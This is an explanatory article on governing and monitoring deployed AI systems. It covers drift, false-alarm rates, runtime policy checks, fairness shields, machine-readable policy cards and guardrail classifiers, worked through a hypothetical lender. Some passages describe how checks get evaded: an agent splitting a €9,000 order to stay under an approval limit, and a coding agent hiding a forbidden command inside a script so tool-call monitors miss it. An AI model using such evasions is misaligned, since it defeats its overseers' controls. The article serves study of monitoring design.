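# Governance and observability of deployed AI systems: rules, guardrails, monitoring and drift detection

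## Governance, observability and the terms they rest on

AI governance and AI observability are two parts of running an AI system after its release, and an organisation can have either without the other. Governance means deciding what the system may do, who is accountable for it and what happens when a rule is broken. Observability is how well people can work out what the system does, and why, from the data it emits.

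A hypothetical lender runs a credit model that scores 2,000 loan applications a week and approves about 60% of them. It also runs a customer assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a week on a rented language model. The lender's written policy requires the credit model to stay accurate and to treat groups of applicants alike. The policy has an owner and a signature, but nobody measures accuracy or equal treatment, so the lender doesn't know whether last week's 1,200 approvals complied with it.

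### The working vocabulary

Monitoring is repeated measurement of a deployed system against an expectation, which can be as loose as "about the same as last month". A rule also specifies what someone must do when a measurement doesn't meet the expectation. Monitoring uses telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces that a running system emits about itself. A trace is the linked record of every step taken to handle one request. For the assistant, it would contain the customer's question, the search for a relevant document, the model's draft and the reply that was sent.

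A label is the true outcome used to judge an output. For the credit model, the label is whether the borrower repaid, which the lender may not learn for a year or more. The lender never gets a label for the 800 applicants it turns down each week, since they have no loan to repay.

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If the mix of loan applicants changes, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, and this is called covariate drift. If the same sort of applicant starts to repay less often, P(Y|X) has changed, and this is called concept drift. Degradation is a fall in the quality of the outputs, whatever its cause. Either can occur without the other. A marketing campaign may cause drift by bringing in younger applicants, whom the model still scores accurately. An engineer may load an old version of the model by mistake, which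 degrades the outputs without any drift. Vendors do not always distinguish the two. DataRobot's *How Model Observability Provides a 360° View of Models in Production*, for example, calls data drift "a key performance metric".

The provider of an AI system develops and supplies it, and the deployer uses it. The lender is the deployer of its assistant, and the firm that rents out the language model is a provider. That split limits what the lender can see.

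Every check makes mistakes, and two rates describe them. The detection rate is the share of real problems that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 conversations with the assistant contain a wrong statement about loan terms. A check with a 90% detection rate flags 18 of them. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 sound conversations. A reviewer then opens 67 conversations and finds a real error in about one in four. At the assistant's full volume, the check raises 3,350 flags a week. The ratio is worse when problems are rarer. With 2 bad conversations per 1,000, the same check would raise about 50 false alarms for every 2 real errors it caught.

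False alarms also add up when checks are infrequent. A weekly test of the credit model with a 5% false alarm rate raises two or three false alarms a year, and ten such tests raise about 26. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large software services, describes how people who receive too many alerts skim them, second-guess them and eventually ignore a real one. The team behind Google's Bigtable storage service once had so many alerts to sort that it often missed the problems that affected users.

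### "Observability", from control theory to AI

The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined observability mathematically in 1959–60. Control theory describes a machine by its state, which is roughly the least one needs to know about its past to predict how it will respond to future inputs. Kalman (1963) stressed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that nobody can measure the state directly. Engineers see outputs, and different states can produce the same output. A system is observable if engineers can work out its state from its outputs over time.

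Observability has an exact test for linear systems. Let the state x be a list of n numbers that changes by x(t+1) = Fx(t), and let the sensor readings be y(t) = Hx(t). *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (Kalman, 1968) gives a test that amounts to checking the rows of H, HF, HF² and so on up to HFⁿ⁻¹. The system is completely observable exactly when n of those rows are linearly independent.

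A cart that rolls freely along a rail illustrates the test. Its state is a position and a velocity, and at each step the position increases by the velocity. A position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so the velocity can be calculated from two position readings. A velocity sensor gives the row (0, 1) twice. These rows are not independent, and the cart's position cannot be determined from any number of velocity readings.

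So collecting more data from the wrong sensor doesn't help, and the behaviour it misses can matter a good deal. Gilbert (1963) noted that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from its outputs. Kalman found cases where two systems respond identically to every test pulse, although one is stable and the other unstable.

By 1968 Kalman had split observability into two concepts, calling a state "observable" if it can be determined from later outputs and "constructible" if it can be determined from earlier ones. An engineer who reads yesterday's logs to learn a system's state today is, strictly speaking, relying on constructibility, but software engineers kept the older term, "observability".

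An early use of the term "observability" in software is Cantrill (2003), *Software Observability*, an internal talk at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Bryan Cantrill returned to the subject three years later in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, published in ACM Queue. He described how, in 1997, Sun's new 64-processor machine kept stalling for minutes at a time during a benchmark. To test each guess about the cause, engineers had to write a special module and load it into the operating system, and a mistake meant a reboot that took about 90 minutes. They took nearly a week to discover that the machine was misconfigured and was acting as a network router.

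Cantrill argued that running software is hard to see because it gives off no light or heat. Engineers can observe it only by altering it to emit data, and they usually removed that code before release because it slowed the product down. Problems therefore appeared in production, while the means of understanding them existed only in development. Sun addressed this with DTrace, a tool that adds probes to a running system and adds no overhead when switched off. A decade after the talk, Twitter (2013) had an Observability team, whose software collected about 170 million metrics a minute from hundreds of services.

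Observability became a less exact term when it moved from control theory to software. Kalman's test determines whether a linear system is observable, but software is more or less observable depending on what its engineers chose to record. The lender has no comparable theorem for determining when it has recorded enough.

AI adds a further difficulty because a language model can return a wrong answer as quickly as a right one, and with as few error codes. *AI Trust OS* (2026) treats AI observability as a separate discipline because such outputs are probabilistic and hard to predict from the model or the prompt. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides the field into five layers: the model's internal activations, its stated confidence, its visible behaviour (reasoning text and tool calls), operational data, and the tracing of infrastructure. The first layer requires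 access to the model's internals. A customer who rents a model generally lacks that access, so the lender has to rely on what it can see from outside.

### Rules with and without measurement

Rules and measurements can combine in four ways, and each fails in a different way. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes remarks from practitioners that fit each of the four.

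The lender's policy is a rule without measurement. Suppose 4% of its approved borrowers default, and a change in the local economy raises the figure to 6%. Each week's approvals then contain 72 future defaults instead of 48, but the policy looks as reassuring as before. Practitioners told NIST that many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their own terms of service. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the firm Token Security in which organisations reported 82% confidence in governing their AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves) but actively monitored only 47.1% of them. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them means little, and some of the unmonitored agents may be trivial, but it is still unclear why organisations are confident about the agents they don't monitor.

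Measurement without a rule looks more diligent. Suppose the lender charts approval rates by age group and finds 62% for one group and 51% for another. If nobody has decided how large a gap is acceptable, the chart just goes into the monthly slides. Anyone who sets a limit later will already know which figures it has to accommodate. One practitioner told NIST that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Google treats any signal that feeds neither a dashboard nor an alert as a candidate for removal. That policy suits server statistics better than lending records, which an investigator may need years later.

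Outside guidance will not always supply the missing rule. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the model-risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, but each bank remains responsible for governing these systems. A US bank with an assistant like the lender's would therefore have to write its own limits.

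An organisation that has neither rules for an AI system nor measurements of it may not know that the system exists. A loan officer who pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot on a private phone is using AI in lending, but no register lists that use. *AI Trust OS* proposes to find unregistered systems through the telemetry that organisations already collect. This should work for a forgotten pilot project on company servers, but not for the private phone, which sends the company no telemetry. Systems can also reach this condition gradually. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* describes financial firms that introduce an agent as a cautious aid to human decisions and then relax the confirmation requirements step by step, until the agent acts with high-risk authority under the rules for a pilot. When a customer challenges a decision, the product, engineering and compliance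 teams are each responsible for part of it, and none can reconstruct who authorised it.

The aim is to have both a rule and a measurement, but governance can still fail when both are in place. Practitioners at NIST's workshops brought up Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it once tracked when people are under pressure to control it. Say the lender reads "accurate" as "no more than 5% of approved loans default". The credit team can meet that limit by cutting approvals to 50% of applicants, turning away the 200 riskiest people it used to accept each week. The default rate falls, but the model is no better at telling good borrowers from bad. The person in charge may also lack the power to act. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a report by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, typically the chief information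 officer, who often had no power to halt a deployment.

### Guardrails in between

A guardrail is a runtime check that can allow, block, change or escalate an input, output or action. If the assistant is not allowed to promise anyone a loan, a guardrail can check each draft reply, block any that contain such a promise and log what it blocked. Because a guardrail enforces a rule and produces telemetry in the same step, it belongs partly to governance and partly to observability.

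The case for guardrails is mostly about speed. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes observability tools as retrospective because they collect data for later inspection and do not directly influence a system during execution. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) goes further with the slogan "Observation is not governance", which it supports with a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of an agent's actions and the gaps fall independently, the chance that it misses at least one of n actions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 actions. The paper favours enforcement inside the execution path, so that each decision is recorded as it happens.

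The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than the slogan claims. Gaps in coverage tend to cluster in particular tools or data sources, so they are probably not independent, and most unchecked actions are harmless. If a guardrail misses 1% of violations, its misses compound in the same way. People also use retrospective data to change behaviour over weeks, by retraining or withdrawing the model, but that is too late for the single conversation in which the assistant promises a loan.

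A guardrail's log doesn't show how many violations the guardrail missed. Suppose it lists 40 blocked promises in a week, all correctly blocked. If the guardrail's detection rate is 80%, the assistant made 50 promises and 10 reached customers. If the rate is 40%, it made 100 and 60 reached customers. The log is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate review of the replies the guardrail allowed.

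### A dispute over words

Companies define monitoring and observability differently. Google acknowledges that monitoring has no uniformly shared vocabulary, even inside the company. DataRobot, which sells tools for running models, tells customers that monitoring shows what the problem is and observability helps explain why it occurred. Google's engineers treat finding out what is broken and why as part of monitoring.

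Sources disagree more substantively about whether governance includes observability. *The Two Boundaries* and *AI Runtime Infrastructure* both separate control over what a system may do from the record of what it did. Some products combine the two. *Traccia* (2026) presents a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, and DataRobot offers governance and monitoring on one platform. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, also combines them by making measurement part of managing risk. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage.

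Both usages are defensible because they describe different things. NIST's framework describes an organisation's duties, and an organisation that writes rules without measuring anything is managing its risks badly. The separation describes what each component can do, since a dashboard cannot block a reply and a written policy cannot count defaults. The separation is more useful for finding out why a particular arrangement failed, because it shows which component was missing.

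### What practitioners reported to NIST

The same NIST report, AI 800-4 (March 2026), provides the broadest evidence on where monitoring falls short. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 invited outsiders and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. About 200 of the participants were outside experts. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the remarks and excerpts into six categories of monitoring.

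| Category | Question | A difficulty that practitioners or papers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift and lost performance; too few reliable labels |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Little insight into who the users are and what they intend |
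| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws, standards and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Their most useful finding is that in functionality monitoring, people seemed fairly sure what they wanted to track but had too few methods for tracking it, while in compliance monitoring the difficulty was mostly in deciding what to measure and less in how to measure it.

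This evidence is qualitative, and it is thin on compliance. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. Compliance drew a smaller share of the remarks than most categories, and the report lists only two difficulties specific to it: the neglected terms of service and a complicated, changing policy landscape. The contrast is a reasonable reading of what people said in 2025, but treating it as a survey result would be a mistake.

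It fits the lender's two promises rather well. For accuracy, the lender knows it wants to compare the model's scores with actual repayment, but the comparison is hard to make because the labels come late or never. Equal treatment is harder to define. It could mean equal approval rates across groups, or equal chances of approval for applicants who would repay, and when groups differ in how often they repay, a model can satisfy one definition and fail the other. The lender could already compute approval rates by group if it records the groups, but someone with authority over the policy first has to decide whether those are the rates that matter.

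## Turning a written rule into something a system can check

Software cannot check a rule such as "the credit model must stay accurate" until somebody decides what counts as accurate, over what period, and who must act when the model falls short. Published standards leave most of these decisions open. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, sets out duties and processes but no rule that a program could run. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a five-step method for turning such requirements into checks that software can run.

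### Koch's method, step by step

Koch's worked example is a procurement agent, an AI system that searches suppliers' catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. In step one, the organisation extracts an objective from a standard or an internal policy, such as "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders". In step two, it rewrites the objective as a control tuple, a list of seven items written κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩.

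| Symbol | Item | In the vendor rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The procurement agent |
| x | Action | Create a purchase order |
| r | Resource or outside effect | The vendor record |
| φ | Condition | The vendor is on the approved list |
| δ | Decision | Allow or deny |
| ε | Evidence | A signed trace of the decision |
| o | Accountable owner | The procurement department |

Much of the value comes from finding the rows that someone can't fill in. If the lender tries this with "treat groups of applicants alike", it can fill in the first three rows but not the condition.

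Step three is to score how suitable the control is for enforcement by a check while the system runs. Under Koch's six criteria, a control is a good candidate if prevention matters more than later correction, the software has all the information it needs before the action, the rule is precise, applying it takes little social or ethical judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and the log will clearly record what the control did.

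Step four assigns the control to one or more layers. The governance layer holds the intent, the owner, the thresholds and the exceptions. The design-time layer limits what the agent can reach, for instance by giving it credentials only for the purchasing system. The runtime layer contains checks and approval gates, and the assurance layer contains logs, audits and drift monitoring. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person. Step five names the evidence and the owner, which mostly means checking that the last two rows of the tuple are filled in.

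Koch applies the method to five requirements. The vendor rule scores high because the software can look up the vendor's ID before any order exists. The rule that "purchases above €5,000 require human approval" also scores high. Limits on system access and replayable records score a little lower. The requirement that supplier ranking stay "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low because a lookup can't determine whether a ranking is fair. For that requirement, Koch relies on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

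The highest and lowest scores look right, but the middling cases could easily go either way, because the rubric has no weights or cut-offs and Koch did not test whether two people would score the same rule alike. Even the €5,000 rule is not fully enforced by checking one order at a time. An agent that needs €9,000 worth of laptops can place two orders of €4,500, and neither needs approval. Whoever wrote the rule presumably meant it to cover split purchases like this.

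### Rules about sequences of actions

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) builds a framework around rules about sequences of steps. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a database and to send external email. Either step is harmless alone, but a read followed by an email may carry confidential data out of the company, and nobody can detect that by inspecting only one of the steps.

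Kaptein and colleagues call the steps that an agent has taken so far on a task its path. A policy is then a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner, P is the path so far, s* is the action the agent proposes to take next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later.

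To cover the email, the organisation labels each data source with a sensitivity level. If s* sends something outside the organisation, the policy returns the highest level the agent has touched during the task, divided by the top of the scale. Otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the lender's assistant could send email, and the lender rates its public interest-rate page 0 and its customer files 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. An email sent after the assistant has read only the rates page scores 0, but the same email scores 0.8 if the assistant has opened a customer's file. A policy engine, the software that intercepts each proposed action, then allows the email, holds it for human approval or blocks it.

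The shared record Σ matters when a sequence spans several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm whose advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, so checking either path alone would find no violation.

Neither prompts nor access control is enough here. An engineer can write "never email customer data without approval" into the agent's prompt, which makes a violation less likely, but the prompt can't block the email if the agent proposes it anyway. Access control can block actions, but in the notation above it is a function of only A and the type of s*, returning 0 if the action is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it is not. Without P, the function must return the same value for an email before the database read and an email after it, so the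 lender could only allow both or forbid both.

The path-based score is crude too, because it also gives 0.8 to a two-line thank-you note if the assistant opened the customer's file first. This paper and Koch's are both conceptual and report no experiments, so it is unknown how often that would happen. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops a policy engine of this kind. The paper states that the engine's scores are so far severity ratings that nobody has calibrated against actual violations.

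### What a monitor cannot enforce

The read-then-email rule is older than AI agents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) uses almost the same rule, "No Send after FileRead", to show how a monitor works. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state at the first read. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it attempts one.

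Schneider then worked out which rules any such monitor could enforce, given that it observes one run of a program and can stop it. A rule must meet three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor observes no others. If the opening steps of a run break the rule, no later step may make the run acceptable, because the run might end before that step. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act on it. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens, so a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties.

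A monitor therefore can't check the rule "Every complaint eventually gets an answer." However long a customer has waited, the answer might still come tomorrow, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Adding a deadline of five working days turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor can still only detect a breach, not prevent it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. Schneider gives a similar example to show that some safety properties can't be enforced either.

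A rule can pass these tests and still fail in practice because no program can reliably evaluate its condition. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents whose actions are irreversible, and compares two rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. The first caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day. A system can enforce this exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient, a method that would also catch the two laptop orders. The second forbids emailing personal data to people outside an approved list. Whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the check relies on a judge, usually another model, that will sometimes be wrong. The lender's ban on promising loans is hard to check for the same reason, since "With your income I can't see a problem" may or may not be a promise.

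Equal treatment of groups fails Schneider's first condition, at least if each application is a separate run. Neither refusing one 24-year-old nor approving one 50-year-old breaches a limit on the gap in approval rates between age groups. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines its title term as a requirement on a whole set of runs. One of its examples is a limit on mean response time over all runs, where whether a three-second delay is acceptable depends on every other delay. The lender can likewise measure its approval gap across all applications, but the gap doesn't justify blocking any particular decision.

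That conclusion depends on what counts as a run. Clarkson and Schneider note that a limit on the mean within each run is an ordinary property of that run. If the lender treats its whole stream of decisions as one run, a program can monitor the gap and intervene. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents such a program. Its inputs are each person's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for changing that recommendation. It overrides recommendations to bring the gap under a set limit after a fixed number of decisions, while keeping the total penalty as low as possible. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) presents a later design that overrides at random, with a probability that rises as the running figure moves away from its target.

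The lender might need few overrides. Say the two age groups with approval rates of 62% and 51% make up all its applicants. With 60% approved overall, about 360 of the 2,000 weekly applicants belong to the group with the lower rate, and narrowing the gap from 11 points to 5 would take about 22 overturned refusals a week. The objection is that an applicant's result would depend on their group and on who applied before them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which one group's acceptance rate is 0.35 over the first 1,000 decisions, against 0.5 for the other group, and the shield would then allow the first group's rate to reach 0.72 over the next 1,000. Two similar people from the same group could get different answers because one applied a month later. A lender would want legal advice before trying this, and whatever caused the gap would still be in the model. So in practice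 it makes more sense to measure equal treatment of groups over a period and then correct any gap at its source.

### How many written rules pass the test

Two studies from 2026 counted how many real or realistic rules a program could check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the written requirements from three benchmarks for AI agents: one mostly about customer service, one for an in-car assistant and one for a medical-records assistant. Fixed program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other 33 concerned tone and manner, not making things up, following a set procedure, or anything that needs common sense.

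The 74% figure is probably too high for company policies. Hong and colleagues started with 80 benchmarks and found that 85% of them stated no verifiable requirements, so the three they analysed are not typical. The share was lowest for the medical assistant, at 34 of 57, and a language model had written those requirements.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies in them.

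| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One event | 29% | "Never push to main directly" |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let" |
| The order of events, or where data came from | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" |
| Judgement of reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" |

A language model sorted the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Sequence rules were much more common here than in the benchmarks, where only five requirements needed a record of earlier steps or of data flows. So Kaptein and colleagues' case is stronger for agents with broad powers than for a customer assistant with a few tools.

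More important for anyone writing rules, Zheng and colleagues also found that 73.6% of the policies a program could check in principle relied on something the text did not supply. For example, a program can't check "Run the full test suite" until someone specifies which command runs it. Schneider had made the related point that a ban on sending messages works only if the monitor covers every way the program can send one. A coding agent can hide a forbidden command inside a script, where a check on its tool calls won't detect it.

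### Three of the lender's rules

The lender's three rules could be turned into the following checks. The numbers are invented, but each row has what a monitoring team would need to start.

| Written rule | Metric | Threshold | Time window | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant must not promise anyone a loan | Conversations containing a promise, in a random sample | 1 per 1,000 | 4 weeks | Head of customer service |
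| The credit model must stay accurate | Actual default rate minus the rate the model predicted for the same loans | 1 percentage point either way | Loans approved in one quarter, read 12 months later | Head of credit risk |
| The model must treat groups of applicants alike | Difference in approval rate between age groups | 5 percentage points | One quarter | Head of compliance |

Only the first rule also gets a runtime check, the guardrail on draft replies. The sample measures what the guardrail misses. The other two rules belong to Koch's assurance layer because the lender can't evaluate either at the moment of a decision. Comparing approval rates is only one way to interpret "alike", and that interpretation is contested.

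The threshold has to suit the length of the window. In a quarter the lender approves about 15,600 loans. If 4% of them default, and defaults are independent, chance alone moves the quarterly rate by about 0.16 points (one standard error), so a gap of a full point is unlikely to be chance. For a single week's 1,200 loans, the standard error is 0.57 points, so even a perfectly accurate model would break the one-point limit about four times a year. Real defaults aren't independent, since a factory closure hits many borrowers at once, so the true noise is larger in both cases.

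### Policy Cards

A table like this is fine for people, but software can't read it reliably. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable version, a file in JSON (a text format for structured data) that accompanies one deployed agent. The file has ten required sections, including the scope, the rules, the obligations, what to log, the target figures, how to change the card, and which clauses of outside frameworks each part supports. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation". This is close to Koch's tuple, with the evidence as an optional field and the owner named once for the whole card.

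One of the example cards governs a bank's payments agent. It allows a payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee if the identity check has passed, the risk score is under 0.70 and a few other conditions hold. It escalates a payment with a higher risk score, or one of 1,000 or more to a new payee. It denies any payment if the customer has failed the identity check or the payee is on a sanctions list. The target is that no more than 1% of payment attempts over 30 days violate the policy. The card also lists events that trigger an immediate review, such as a transfer to a sanctioned party.

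Before deployment, a validator rejects any card with a missing section, an unknown effect or an expiry date before its start date. Because each card has a version number, an auditor can see which rules were in force on a given day.

A valid card can still contain a bad policy. For example, a low-risk payment of 2,500 to a known payee is too large for the "allow" rule that Mavračić prints, but meets none of the conditions for escalation or denial. Another rule in the full card may cover it, but none of the validator's published checks tests for cases that no rule covers. An organisation using this format would benefit from a default, such as escalating whatever no rule matches. The evidence for Policy Cards consists of worked examples in banking, health care and defence, with no results from a live deployment.

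### Who sets the thresholds

None of these methods specifies which thresholds to use. Koch puts thresholds in the governance layer and says the €5,000 limit comes from neither ISO nor NIST. Kaptein and colleagues call the scores at which their engine intervenes "organizational choices". Under Mavračić's scheme, compliance and governance specialists write the card and engineers make the system conform to it.

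That division of labour gives authority to the right people. At 50,000 conversations a week, a limit of 1 promise per 1,000 conversations means that 50 customers could be wrongly promised a loan every week before anyone has to act, although the written rule forbids all such promises. Whoever answers for the policy should decide whether to accept that difference, and an engineer configuring a dashboard usually isn't that person. But compliance staff working alone could easily choose the one-point weekly limit that raises four false alarms a year, so they need the engineers' calculations before they sign.

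Kaptein and colleagues propose a more formal approach, a risk budget B that caps the expected number of violations across all agents. With B = 0.1, the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment. This is attractive because a risk officer can argue about the number. The budget works only if a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation, and no organisation yet has the labelled data to establish that. Combining scores can also block an action that no single policy would block. The engine combines policies as 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), so an action that scores 0.1 under each of ten policies gets a combined score of 0.65, which may be enough to block it.

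They advise running a new policy in flag-only mode first, logging what it would have done without acting on it. This is sensible, provided that the lender sets its largest acceptable approval gap before the trial and uses the trial only to check whether the measurement is steady enough to support that limit.

### When the metric displaces the aim

In the earlier example of Goodhart's law, a credit team met a limit on defaults by turning away more applicants. That tactic would not work on the metric in the lender's table, which is the difference between the predicted and actual default rates. Rejecting risky applicants lowers both rates, so the difference stays about the same.

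The credit team could pass a check on the difference between predicted and actual default rates without making the model any better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Each quarter, the team could shift all the predictions up or down to match the latest defaults, which would shrink the difference to almost nothing. In the extreme case, a model that predicted a 4% risk for every applicant would pass as long as 4% defaulted. The lender therefore needs a second measure, such as how often a borrower who repaid had a better score than one who defaulted. It would help if someone outside the credit team calculated both.

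A metric can also miss the rule's aim before anyone is under pressure to meet it. Koch warns of translations that have "narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic". Hong and colleagues provide an example from a benchmark in which an airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't judge what counts as asking, so they suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program could enforce that perfectly and log full compliance, but a customer who writes "I want my money back for the missed connection" would get nothing.

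## Guardrails: checks that block, change or escalate an action

A guardrail can act before the model reads the message, before the software carries out an action the model proposes, or before the customer sees the reply. Suppose a logged-in customer writes to the lender's assistant, "I take home €3,200 a month. Will I get a €10,000 loan? And please move my payment date to the 15th."

### One request, three checks

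The input check runs first and examines only the customer's side of the conversation. It might mask a card number, or pass a customer in serious distress to a member of staff. It lets this message through. Stopping a request here uses little compute because the main model hasn't run yet, but for the same reason the input check can't catch the assistant's mistakes.

The assistant then proposes a tool call, a request to run a function in the lender's other software, in this case one that changes a payment date. The tool-call check compares the customer number in the request with the login, and the new date with the dates the contract allows. Koch places runtime checks mainly at this point, where software can inspect an action before it has an outside effect. Koch also lists delay as a possible response, which would suit a change that a colleague has to confirm.

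Finally, the model drafts a reply: "I've moved your payment date. With your income, the loan won't be a problem." The output check flags the second sentence, and the software replaces it with a statement that only a full application can determine whether the customer gets the loan. The payment date has already changed by then, so an output check could not have prevented a wrong change.

An output check that sees only the reply can also misjudge it, because the reply's meaning may depend on the question. "Yes, definitely" is a promise if the customer asked about getting a loan but harmless if they asked about opening hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this in its filters against weapons-related requests. Anthropic replaced separate checks on inputs and outputs with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply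 together with the conversation that led to it. The classifier scores text in batches while the model is writing, so users don't have to wait for a finished draft, but they may read half of a bad answer before the check stops the rest. The lender's replies are only a few sentences long, so the lender could hold each one until the check finishes.

### Rules, classifiers and models that read a policy

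| Type of check | Takes in | Returns | Delay and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Exact fields or text patterns | Allow or deny, the same every time | A lookup, close to nothing |
| Trained classifier | The message, the reply or both | A score, or a verdict with a category | One run of a small model |
| Activation probe (a very small classifier) | The main model's internal activations | A running score as the text appears | Close to nothing, but needs access to the model |
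| Language model with a written policy | The policy and the conversation | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | A full model call, longer if it writes out its reasoning |

A fixed rule works well for checking the payment date but poorly for detecting promises. A list of forbidden phrases that includes "you will get the loan" would flag "I can't say whether you will get the loan" and miss "the loan won't be a problem".

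A trained classifier learns the distinction from labelled examples and usually gives a very simple output. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, returns a safe or unsafe verdict and the highest-scoring policy category, although its developers built the training data using a far more detailed set of subcategories. Software can easily act on such a verdict, but a reviewer learns little from it about what was wrong with the text.

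When a language model reads the policy to check conversations, compliance staff can change the check within a day by editing a sentence. This flexibility requires extra computation on every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier paper on its filters, estimates the computation a check needs by counting the tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes, using 1,000 exchanges sampled from real traffic. A model prompted to reason before it answers writes a variable number of tokens, while Anthropic's trained output classifier writes none because it produces its score directly.

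Suppose the lender's policy is 1,500 tokens long, the average conversation is 500, and the checking model writes 200 tokens of reasoning per conversation. At 50,000 conversations a week, the model reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million. A trained classifier doesn't need the policy text, so it reads 25 million tokens and writes almost nothing. The checking model is slower mostly because it writes its reasoning one token at a time.

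Activation probes need even less compute, because the main model has already computed the activations they use. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate model. But probes depend closely on the conditions they were built for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that Google's probes for cyber misuse failed to generalise to long inputs when trained on short ones. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) works for one fixed policy and one model, so changing either presumably means retraining it. The lender rents its model, so it can use a probe only if the provider runs one.

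### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100 of the assistant's 50,000 weekly conversations (0.2%) break a rule. A check with a 90% detection rate catches 90 of them. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 499 of the 49,900 conversations that break no rule. Only 90 of the 589 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of conversations that break a rule, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

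dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

When p is this small, the false alarm rate f affects the share much more than the detection rate d does. Perfect detection would raise the share only from 15% to 17%, while halving f would raise it to 27%.

When a classifier returns a score, the lender chooses the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. The rates below for the other thresholds are invented, and so are the rates for a second check that re-examines only the conversations the first one flags. The second check confirms 95% of the real violations it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the sound conversations as violations.

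| Arrangement | Violations caught, of 100 | Sound conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check (90% detection, 1% false alarms) | 90 | 499 | 15% |
| Higher threshold (70%, 0.2%) | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Lower threshold (97%, 5%) | 97 | 2,495 | 4% |
| Original check, then second check | 86 | 25 | 77% |
| Lower threshold, then second check | 92 | 125 | 42% |

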